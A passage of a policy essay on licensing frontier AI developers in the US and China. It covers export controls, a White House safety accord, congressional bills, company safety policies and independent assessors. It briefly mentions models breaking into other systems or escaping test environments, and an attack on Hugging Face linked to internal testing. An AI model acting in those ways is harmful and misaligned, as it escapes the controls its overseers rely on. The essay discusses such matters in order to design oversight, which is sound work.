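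The framework also gives developers its own incentives to take part, as Reddy explains in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*. The threshold is secret, so a developer can learn whether its model is covered only by approaching the government. The government also helps choose which companies get early access, so a developer that takes part can offer its customers something valuable. A developer could still decline and bet that the government would do nothing, but after June that would be risky. A source told Axios that companies take part partly to stay in the government's "good graces" (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026).

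The term "licensing" fits some of these events better than others. For 18 days, Anthropic legally needed a licence to let foreigners use its models. No law stopped OpenAI from releasing GPT-5.6, but it had planned an open launch, changed its plan when officials asked, and waited for their approval. For most purposes, that is close enough to licensing. The framework is secret, so it is hard to judge whether the same is true of models released since August.

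An ordinary licensing system would protect developers better. A casino or minicab company can read the standard it has to meet and appeal if the regulator refuses a licence. A developer that agrees to an informal request has no refusal to appeal, although the US Supreme Court recognised in *NRA v. Vullo* that officials can coerce without a formal order.

The Center for American Progress accepts that a government may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model quickly, and that the controls on Mythos may have been legitimate. It wants Congress to create a temporary power to do so, with public disclosure and court review. Anthropic also says the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a clear process set out in law. The argument is therefore mainly about what should limit this power, rather than whether the government should have it.

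### An accord on internal controls

The government's first broad request about internal governance came on 29 September, when six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) lists its four layers:

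- controls on models during training and use, to detect dangerous abilities and stop models from breaking into other systems
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and fixes problems
- an outside auditor that checks them independently
- an independent committee of the board that reads the audit reports and makes sure managers act on them.

All four have the form of governance conditions, and they apply both before and after a model's release. But the accord is not attached to any licence or other privilege and has no enforcement mechanism, though Trump called it "morally binding".

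On 3 December, officials met the six signatories (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) to agree on dates. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), each company is to have its internal team and outside auditor by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the board committees will "aim" to meet by then.

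These dates will make it easy to check which companies have appointed an auditor, but not whether the auditor can see anything important. Each company hires its own auditor, as the factories in Gujarat did before researchers assigned auditors at random. It is also too early to know whether the accord has changed what the companies do. In June the government could withhold something very valuable from Anthropic, and it asked mainly for a safer product. In September it asked for boards and auditors without offering or withholding anything in particular. The companies still had reasons to want good relations with the government, and by October the Federal Trade Commission was investigating several AI companies.

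### Chips and the companies that buy them

Export controls work better for chips than for models. The R Street Institute notes that they depend on physical chokepoints, and officials can track a chip by its serial number. The conditions on chip exports also regulate companies' internal procedures more closely, although the company being regulated is usually the foreign buyer.

In October 2024 the Commerce Department let foreign data centres apply to become *validated end users*, which could receive advanced American chips without a separate licence for each shipment. Applicants had to describe their physical and computer security, customers, record-keeping and training on export rules, and accept visits from American officials. In November 2025 the department allowed G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips each, on condition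 that they met strict security and reporting requirements.

The department applied similar conditions to chip exports to China in January 2026, when it began to consider licences for Nvidia's H200 and comparable chips case by case. Among other things, the buyer needed procedures for screening its customers, so that banned organisations could not rent the chips over the internet.

These conditions do apply to a buyer's internal rules, and an inspector can check some of them by counting chips or reading customer records. But they are meant to keep chips and the models that run on them away from the wrong people. A buyer could meet all of them and still have no procedure for deciding whether a model it had trained was safe to use.

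When Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in 2024, the two companies gave the American and Emirati governments binding assurances. The companies say these covered responsible development of AI as well as security. G42 also agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its systems. The agreement shows that a government can ask for more than secure buildings when a company badly wants American technology. However, a general promise to develop AI responsibly is much harder to check than the removal of equipment.

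### Tax breaks and permits for data centres

By 2025 more than 30 American states exempted data centres from some sales tax. An exemption can save a company hundreds of millions of dollars when it fills a large building with chips. The exemptions usually come with conditions on investment and jobs. Virginia required an investment of $150 million and, in most places, 50 jobs paying at least one and a half times the local average. Illinois required $250 million and 20 jobs, and the building also had to be carbon-neutral or meet a green building standard.

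Permits mostly deal with effects on the neighbours. When the health department in Memphis, Tennessee, approved 15 gas turbines for Elon Musk's AI company xAI in July 2025, it set limits on their emissions but had no reason to ask how xAI tested its models.

Illinois has since regulated frontier developers as well, and Mondaq reports that it was the first state to pass a requirement for yearly independent audits of frontier AI models. It did this through a separate safety law instead of making the audit a condition of the tax break. That was probably sensible, since a developer could avoid such a condition by renting computers in another state. Many data centres also belong to cloud companies that serve several developers, so the condition would apply to the cloud company instead of the developers.

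### China's filing before release

China already requires something like a deployment licence. Since August 2023, a company that offers the Chinese public a generative AI service capable of influencing public opinion has had to carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Formally, this is a filing, but officials test the models themselves and may require the company to make changes. By the end of 2024 the regulator had registered 302 services.

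The Chinese system regulates companies' internal management much more than the American release reviews do. Rules in force since March 2022 require companies to have internal systems for reviewing algorithms, considering ethics, protecting data and handling emergencies, along with staff to run them. Under a technical standard from February 2024, companies were to name someone responsible for intellectual property in their training data. People who labelled training data could not also check the labels on the same task, much like the separation of duties banks use to prevent fraud.

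The standard also sets minimum test results for the model. The company must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and when it tests the model on a random sample of 1,000, at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions that it ought to refuse, and no more than 5% of a sample that it ought to answer, so a model that refused everything would fail. These requirements are harder to meet through paperwork alone than a requirement to have an ethics procedure, though a company that writes its own questions can make them easy. The officials' separate tests partly address this problem.

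Most of the test concerns what a model says. The standard lists 31 risks, beginning with content that offends "core socialist values" and including discrimination, privacy and commercial wrongdoing. Much less of it concerns whether a developer could lose control of a model. The 2023 rules also exclude models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the Chinese public, so they don't cover the kind of internal testing that went wrong at OpenAI. China's filing shows that a state can combine conditions on management with a measurable test before release, though many people outside China would object to what this test measures.

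### The Defense Department and Anthropic's usage rules

A government can also press a company to loosen an internal rule. In 2025 the US Defense Department gave Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million. Anthropic did not allow customers to use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that choose and attack targets without human involvement. Early in 2026 the department demanded that Anthropic permit all lawful uses.

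The department said it had no intention of using the models in either of the ways Anthropic feared, but it objected to a private supplier deciding which lawful operations the armed forces may carry out. Anthropic answered that AI was not yet reliable enough to control such weapons, and that the law had not caught up with the surveillance AI made possible. Both positions are reasonable, because elected governments should control the armed forces and a supplier may decline to sell a product for a use it considers unsafe.

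Anthropic refused to remove the limits. On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that he would label the company a "supply chain risk", which restricts military contractors' use of its products. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department within about a day.

Ending the contract would have been an ordinary purchasing decision, but the label also threatened Anthropic's business with other companies. In March a federal judge in California blocked the measures, finding that the government had probably retaliated against Anthropic for protected speech. In April an appeal court in Washington declined to suspend a separate designation made under another law. The Center for American Progress, writing after the August framework, described the legal fight as ongoing.

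The administration meanwhile looked for more general ways to stop suppliers from imposing such limits. In May it was considering some form of licensing or approval for restrictions that AI companies place on government use, according to Axios' *AI+ Government*. A presidential memorandum of 5 June directed that no company should be able to disable, degrade or substantially change an AI system that the armed forces depend on without the government's approval. A developer that sells to the military on those terms can still have a rule against dangerous uses, but it can't enforce that rule by switching the system off.

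## What conditions on an AI licence could require, and how they could be checked

Several proposals in Congress would go further in regulating AI developers' internal rules than the government's interventions of 2026 did. None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026. A few would set conditions on a developer's board, its safety staff or how it decides to train a model.

### Permission to build, train or release

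Smith (2024), in *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, divides frontier model development into three stages: assembling the chips, training the model and deploying it. A government could license any of them. In Smith's example, Microsoft would need a licence for the data centre behind ChatGPT, and OpenAI would need one licence to train a model there and another to offer it to customers.

A licence required only for release would not stop a foreign state from stealing a model during training. Smith would therefore require secure buildings and hardware from the first stage, regular tests during training, and monitoring after release. A government could instead issue a single licence at release and refuse it if the developer had trained the model carelessly. That would be simpler, but officials would find it harder to refuse once the developer had spent its money and customers were waiting.

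*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes applying AI rules to certain companies, for instance those that spend more than a set amount each year on AI research. Most proposals instead base coverage on the model, often one trained with more than 10^26 operations (the arithmetic steps a computer performs). Rules for companies could deal with everything a company does, including how it guards its algorithms and whether an employee could sabotage its safety systems. The paper does not propose a licence and leaves open how strict the rules should be. But its approach suits governance conditions, because these apply to parts of a company, such as its board or safety officer.

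### The bills in Congress

The MONITOR Act is the clearest example of a deployment licence. Senator Adam Schiff introduced it on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. A developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model, and independent organisations would test the model. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) think the Act would in effect put the Trump administration's current practice into law.

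The American AI Security Act, introduced in November by Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, would create a licence with a deadline for the regulator. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* explains that the National Security Agency (NSA) would have 30 days to examine a model, with the option of another 30. The developer would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before release, but could release the model if the agency missed its deadline. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes an earlier proposal by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal for compulsory testing by the Department of Energy.

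Representative Pramila Jayapal's National AI Charter Act, still an outline rather than a bill, would license the company itself, much as the government charters national banks. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) lists its conditions, which would regulate internal governance more closely than any of the others. The board would have to include a technical safety specialist, a union representative and a public-interest advocate. An independent chief safety officer would report to the board, and executives would certify compliance every quarter under penalty of perjury. A company worth $1 billion or more would need Congress to approve its charter, and every charter would need fresh approval after ten years.

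The SAFE AI Act would let the commerce secretary block the release of an AI model, although developers would not have to apply for permission. Three members of the House, including one Republican, published a draft on 2 December. Models would have to meet government standards, and government evaluators would work inside AI companies to test them before release or internal use. Hashim and colleagues add that the Commerce Department's AI testing centre could require a company to keep to limits on how fast its models' abilities grow and to keep people in charge of its research. This would be an unusual governance condition because it would restrict how far a company may automate its own work.

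The FRONTIER Act would license assessors instead of developers. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced it in July, and Trahan has since revised it without Obernolte formally joining. The July text of the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a frontier developer as any company with a model trained with more than 10^26 operations. A large frontier developer is one that has had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years. It would have to publish a safety framework, follow it, and hire an outside auditor each year to check that it does. A very large frontier developer is one that has had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion. A licensed private assessor would also have to judge whether its framework, governance and handling of risks are good enough.

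"Good enough" means that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. Profitable models can pass this standard easily. A model that would bring $10 billion of benefits passes even if it has a 10% chance of causing $10 billion of damage, because its expected damage is $1 billion. Regulations could tighten the standard, but Hashim and colleagues say the revised bill sets no binding federal safety standards. *Congress moves at tech pace* calls the July version "a visibility bill at heart".

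Anthropic also drafted a bill under which only a court could have halted a model. Politico published the leaked draft in October. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might make a dangerous release harder to stop than it is now. The company has since changed its position. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined legislation that would let the government block unsafe models, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*.

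| Proposal | What needs permission | Main conditions | Who checks | If the developer fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smith's three licences | Data centres, training and release | Security, testing and monitoring | A government agency | No licence |
| National AI Charter Act | Operating as an AI company | Board seats, a safety chief, sworn certificates | A new federal authority | No right to operate |
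| MONITOR Act | Release | Passing an evaluation | Independent organisations | No release |
| American AI Security Act | Release, unless the NSA is late | Carrying out the NSA's recommendations | The NSA | No release |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Nothing | Government safety standards, human oversight of research | Government evaluators inside the company | Blocked release, fines, liability for harm |
| FRONTIER Act (July text) | Acting as an assessor | A published framework and governance to carry it out | Private auditors and licensed assessors | Penalties, or suspension if catastrophe is imminent |

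The first four are licences in the strict sense, because a developer must get permission before it acts. The penalties in the last row come from WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

### How developers have treated their own safety policies

A licence condition requiring a developer to follow its own safety policy is only as good as that policy. Leading developers have published such policies since 2023, and their record is mixed.

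Some AI companies have missed their own safety commitments. In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it called experimental, without the safety report it had promised for major models. It published one weeks later. That May, Elon Musk's xAI missed its own deadline for a finished safety policy.

More often, developers changed the policy. In April 2025 OpenAI gave itself the option of relaxing some safeguards if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable ones. The next month, about a week before first applying its stricter security standard to a model, Anthropic narrowed the standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a promise not to train more capable models unless it could show in advance that its safeguards were adequate. It argued that stopping on its own would let less careful companies set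 the pace of development, and promised regular risk reports instead.

Companies wrote the early versions of their policies before they knew much about the risks, so a later change does not necessarily mean the policy was cosmetic. But a rule does not really bind a developer that can rewrite it shortly before it becomes burdensome. A licence could deal with this by requiring notice, say 60 days, before a developer weakens its policy, and by applying the old version to any model already in training.

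There is also some evidence that companies comply in substance. Amodei wrote in November that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. OpenAI held back a model in September. Both delays presumably cost the companies money, which makes them better evidence than any published policy, although outsiders cannot see how often the companies decided against similar delays.

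### What California, New York and Illinois require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, turned some of these voluntary policies into legal duties. A developer with a model trained using more than 10^26 operations and yearly revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework, follow it, and explain any significant change within 30 days. It must also describe its internal governance and send the state's emergency office summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from its own internal use of models. Developers must report serious safety incidents to the same office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The law protects employees who report dangers, and the attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

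In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) describe the approach as trusting companies to design their safeguards while giving government bodies the means to check the companies' claims. They accept that California still has to strengthen these checks.

SB 53 works much like Australia's rule that exempt bodies must follow their own rules, and it gives developers the same reason to promise less. In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own policy required for models with high cyber risk. OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied only if the model could also act on its own for long periods, and that its wording had been ambiguous. If a regulator accepts a developer's reading of an ambiguous policy, the developer also has a reason to keep the policy ambiguous.

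Other states are adding requirements. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require yearly independent audits from 2028, according to the lawyer Jonathan Tam in *United States*. Audits make it harder for companies to break their commitments, but they don't make weak commitments stronger. ARI (2026) and other campaign groups told the Senate in September that neither lawmakers nor the public can tell whether companies follow even their own commitments. The groups want the government to write the standards as well as require the audits.

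### What assessors inside the companies can see

In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had given six employees of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, access much like that of its own staff. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators see less and have less freedom to publish. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

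METR's work on Anthropic shows what reviewers can learn with this access. On 5 November, METR estimated from internal data that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It also found that the company's August risk report had understated the acceleration. Five days later, Anthropic said it had reached its safety policy's threshold for accelerated progress. It based this on expected rather than observed progress, so METR's findings may not have been the reason. Still, a reviewer with only published documents would have had little basis for correcting the August report.

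Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help other developers speed up. That is a reasonable concern, but the redactions mean the public has to trust METR's estimate without being able to check it. A licence could let the assessor give an unredacted report to the regulator and publish a shorter one.

Both companies agreed to these arrangements voluntarily, so they can presumably decline to renew them. An assessor who wants to keep the work may therefore soften a report without being asked. Assessors also cannot make a company act on their findings. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), who used to work on responsible AI at Meta, argues that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior" without other tools (Broadband Breakfast, *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior*, 2026).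 A licence is one such tool, because a regulator could make renewal depend on fixing the problems an assessor found.

### A safety officer who can halt a training run

Suppose a training licence requires that a safety officer can halt a run. A regulator could write that condition in four ways.

| Version | What the licence requires | How a developer could comply emptily | What would expose it |
|---|---|---|---|
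| Text | The safety policy says the officer may halt any run | Another clause lets the chief executive restart it at once | Reading the whole policy and asking engineers whose order they would obey |
| Structure | A full-time officer reports to the board, and only the board can dismiss them | The officer has no staff, cannot see test results and earns a bonus if the model ships on time | The officer's contract, budget and access records, and interviews with former officers |
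| Procedure | The officer reviews test results at set points and must approve before the run continues | The officer approves everything within minutes | Time stamps, and a planted result that ought to fail |
| Result | The run stops within an hour of an order and stays stopped until the officer is satisfied | Engineers resume it under another name or in another data centre | The data centre's records of chip use, compared with the list of declared runs |

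An unannounced drill would test several of these conditions at once. The assessor would ask the officer to order a halt at two in the morning and time how long the training run takes to stop. Developers save copies of a model as they train it, so the run can resume from the last copy. If the chips cost $3 million a day, an hour's halt costs about $125,000, which is very little for a company that can afford such a run.

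A drill shows that the officer can stop a run. To judge whether they would, the assessor needs the full list of the officer's decisions. Suppose a conscientious officer would halt the run at one review in ten. That officer would have a 59% chance of approving five reviews in a row, so five approvals in a row are only weak evidence that an officer is unwilling to halt a run. The chance of approving 40 in a row is about 1.5%. The one-in-ten figure is a guess, and a careful developer might bring the officer fewer bad results, so an assessor should treat 40 approvals in a row as a reason to look more closely at the tests.

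An assessor could plant a failing test result in the officer's papers, much as paired testers are used to check landlords for discrimination. One board member would know about it and could prevent an unnecessary halt. An officer who approved the planted result would either not have read the papers or not have felt free to object. Developers would learn to expect planted results, which would be useful if it made officers read every result.

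The records of chip use are most valuable when someone other than the developer keeps them. If the developer rents its computers, a cloud company holds the records, and a hardware licence of the kind Smith describes could require that company to show them to the regulator. A developer that owns its data centre would be reporting on itself, so the regulator would want meters it could read directly.

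Even the result version does not ensure that the officer halts the right runs. A condition that no model may escape its test environment would come closer to what the public wants, but a regulator would discover a breach only after the escape. A regulator that can make only two checks should probably choose the drill and the full list of decisions, because together they test whether the officer has the power to halt runs and uses it.

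### Ways around a licence

A licence can require all this and still fail if a developer can easily avoid needing one.

**Internal use.** A deployment licence does not cover a model that the developer keeps for itself. This gap is serious because a model that speeds up AI research may be worth more to its developer if used internally than if sold. Two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security shut down dangerous systems. But Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill covers only systems offered to other people and incidents outside structured testing, so it would probably not have applied to that attack. The bill also applies only if the operator earned at least $500 million from the system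 in the previous year, which, read literally, would exclude any new model.

The July text of the FRONTIER Act is better because a developer's framework must explain how it decides whether to use a model internally, but the developer still makes the decision. The SAFE AI Act's tests would come before internal use, and Amodei's outline also includes a risk assessment at that point. A training licence would close most of the gap if the regulator kept some control over the finished model.

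A company with no products could also escape the FRONTIER Act's heavier duties. The Act counts a company as large only if its spending and revenue are both high enough, so one that spent $5 billion of investors' money on a powerful model and sold nothing would have to meet only the lightest requirements. Counting a company as large if either is high enough would fix this.

A developer that moved abroad would still need a release licence to sell to Americans. A training licence would be easier to avoid, because the developer could train in a foreign data centre. The United States could respond by licensing American companies wherever they train, or by attaching conditions to the chips it exports, as it has done in the Gulf. Moving researchers and computers is expensive, and few developers would do it to avoid a 30-day review. A long ban on training would be a stronger reason to leave. Amodei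 opposes a general pause partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first.

State licences are weaker than national ones because a developer can leave a state more easily than it can leave the country. As more states copy SB 53, a developer has less to gain by moving from one state to another.

**Open weights.** Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy and change them, and a regulator cannot get them back by withdrawing the licence. Any licence would therefore have to come before publication. Licensing would also do little about foreign models that Americans can download. MeriTalk reports that the China FIREWALL Act would keep Chinese open-weight models off federal government devices and stop agencies buying software that relies on them. Private users could still run them. A government could license the cloud companies that run such models for customers,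 but it could hardly license everyone who runs one on their own computer.

**Training below the threshold.** Ball and Ramakrishnan cite OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model from 2024 that outperformed many frontier models at coding but was almost certainly trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. Such models improve when they use more computing on each question, which a threshold based on training does not count.

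The problem has since grown. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. A licence required only above that threshold would therefore have missed several of the world's most capable models. The July text of the FRONTIER Act lets officials raise the threshold but not lower it, although developers are learning to build more capable models with less computing.

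A developer could also stay under the licensing threshold through how it counts its computing. Suppose it uses 6 × 10^25 operations to train a model, 3 × 10^25 to refine it, and 4 × 10^25 to run an older model that writes the training data. The total is 1.3 × 10^26, which requires a licence, but it falls to 9 × 10^25 if the operations used to write the data don't count. The FRONTIER Act's definition counts refinement but does not mention the computing used to create data.

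Ball and Ramakrishnan propose using the company's spending as the trigger. Spending is harder to disguise because companies already report it to investors and tax authorities, and a spending trigger would cover efficient models from big developers. It would miss a small company that found a much cheaper method. A regulator could reduce that risk by also covering any model with dangerous abilities, although officials would first have to find the model and test it.

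### Whether licences would protect the biggest developers

Smith, who favours licensing, warns that complicated rules could lock in a few powerful companies, and Bogen and her colleagues at CDT have warned of "regulatory moats". The cost of compliance is much the same whatever a company's size. If assessments and staff cost $20 million a year, that is 0.6% of the AI spending of a developer that spends $10 billion over three years, but 6% for one that spends $1 billion. OpenAI's support for the FRONTIER Act is consistent with those warnings, but also with a sincere wish for oversight.

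The usual response is to exempt smaller companies, as the FRONTIER Act does by using licensed assessors only for the very largest. This protects competition but leaves another gap, since a smaller developer may still build something dangerous. Jayapal's charter would break up large companies by stopping them from owning both AI models and the infrastructure that runs them. But its $1 billion threshold is low for an industry where investors value young companies very highly, and a start-up that needed an act of Congress to keep growing might prefer to sell itself to a rival.

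### Whether there are enough good assessors

Smith wrote in 2024 that the science of AI evaluation was in its infancy. Models and tests have both improved since then, but adequate methods are still lacking. The Institute for Security and Technology objected in *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) that the audits and severe-risk tests in OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law rely on methods that do not yet exist. Nat Purser, whose institute wants compulsory audits, said in AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) that more powerful models are harder to oversee. Gottheimer says outside testers lack the staff and security clearances to replace government reviews.

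The people who understand these systems also move between the companies and their overseers. METR now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI. Three contributors or advisers to Singer and colleagues' report have since taken new jobs, one at Anthropic, one at OpenAI and one at the California office that receives incident reports. These moves do not make their advice wrong, and a rule barring anyone with industry ties would exclude many of the best-qualified assessors.

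Fathom (2026), a non-profit that developed the idea of licensed private assessors, expects competition to increase their number and improve their methods. But assessors could also compete by being lenient if developers choose them, as factories in Gujarat chose their auditors. To try to prevent this, the July text of the FRONTIER Act requires officials to revoke an assessor's licence if a model it verified turns out not to be safe enough. The assessor keeps its licence if it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer ignored.

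That rule punishes careless approval, but it also encourages assessors to list every conceivable fault to protect themselves. A developer who receives 300 recommendations may then miss the few that matter. It would be better for the regulator to assign assessors from a licensed pool, pay them from a common fund and re-check some of their work, as the researchers in Gujarat did.

### Political abuse

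A government that can block a company's main product can also threaten to do so to get its way in other disputes with the company. The export controls on Anthropic in June 2026, during its court fight with the Defense Department, raised the suspicion that this was happening. Jayapal's charter would be especially open to this misuse, because Congress would vote on large companies one at a time.

Anthropic's October draft left the decision to a judge. A court is harder to misuse, but it usually needs evidence and argument, and a dangerous model can do harm within hours. An emergency order that lapsed after perhaps 14 days unless a judge extended it would let officials act quickly without giving them open-ended control. The SAFE AI Act's sponsors promise both "targeted emergency authority" and due process (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping,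 Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

The SAFE AI Act's timetable makes abuse easier, however. The commerce secretary could halt a model almost immediately, but most of the bill's other measures, including most of the rules that might guide or restrain officials, would not start for 18 months. Congress could reduce the danger by listing in the law itself the few grounds for an emergency halt and what the developer must do to end it.

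### Slow decisions

Wells Fargo waited more than seven years for the Federal Reserve to lift its asset cap. An AI model can be out of date in months, so a delay that a bank could survive might amount to a ban on the model.

The American AI Security Act protects developers by letting them release a model if the NSA is late in reviewing it. The public's protection therefore depends on whether the agency has enough staff to finish reviews on time. If it can review two models at a time and each review takes 30 days, it can finish about 24 a year. If developers submit 40 new or substantially changed models in a year, about 16 will pass their deadline without a completed review, unless the agency spends less time on each. Developers could cause such a backlog by submitting many minor updates at once.

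Under the opposite rule, a model stays off the market until the regulator approves it, so the developer bears the consequences of the regulator's delays. This also gives the developer a reason to supply complete information promptly, which default approval does not. A regulator could combine the two rules by starting the time limit for a decision only when the application is complete, charging fees that pay for enough reviewers, and allowing minor updates with only a short notice. The few models that score highest on tests of dangerous abilities should stay off the market until the regulator explicitly approves them.
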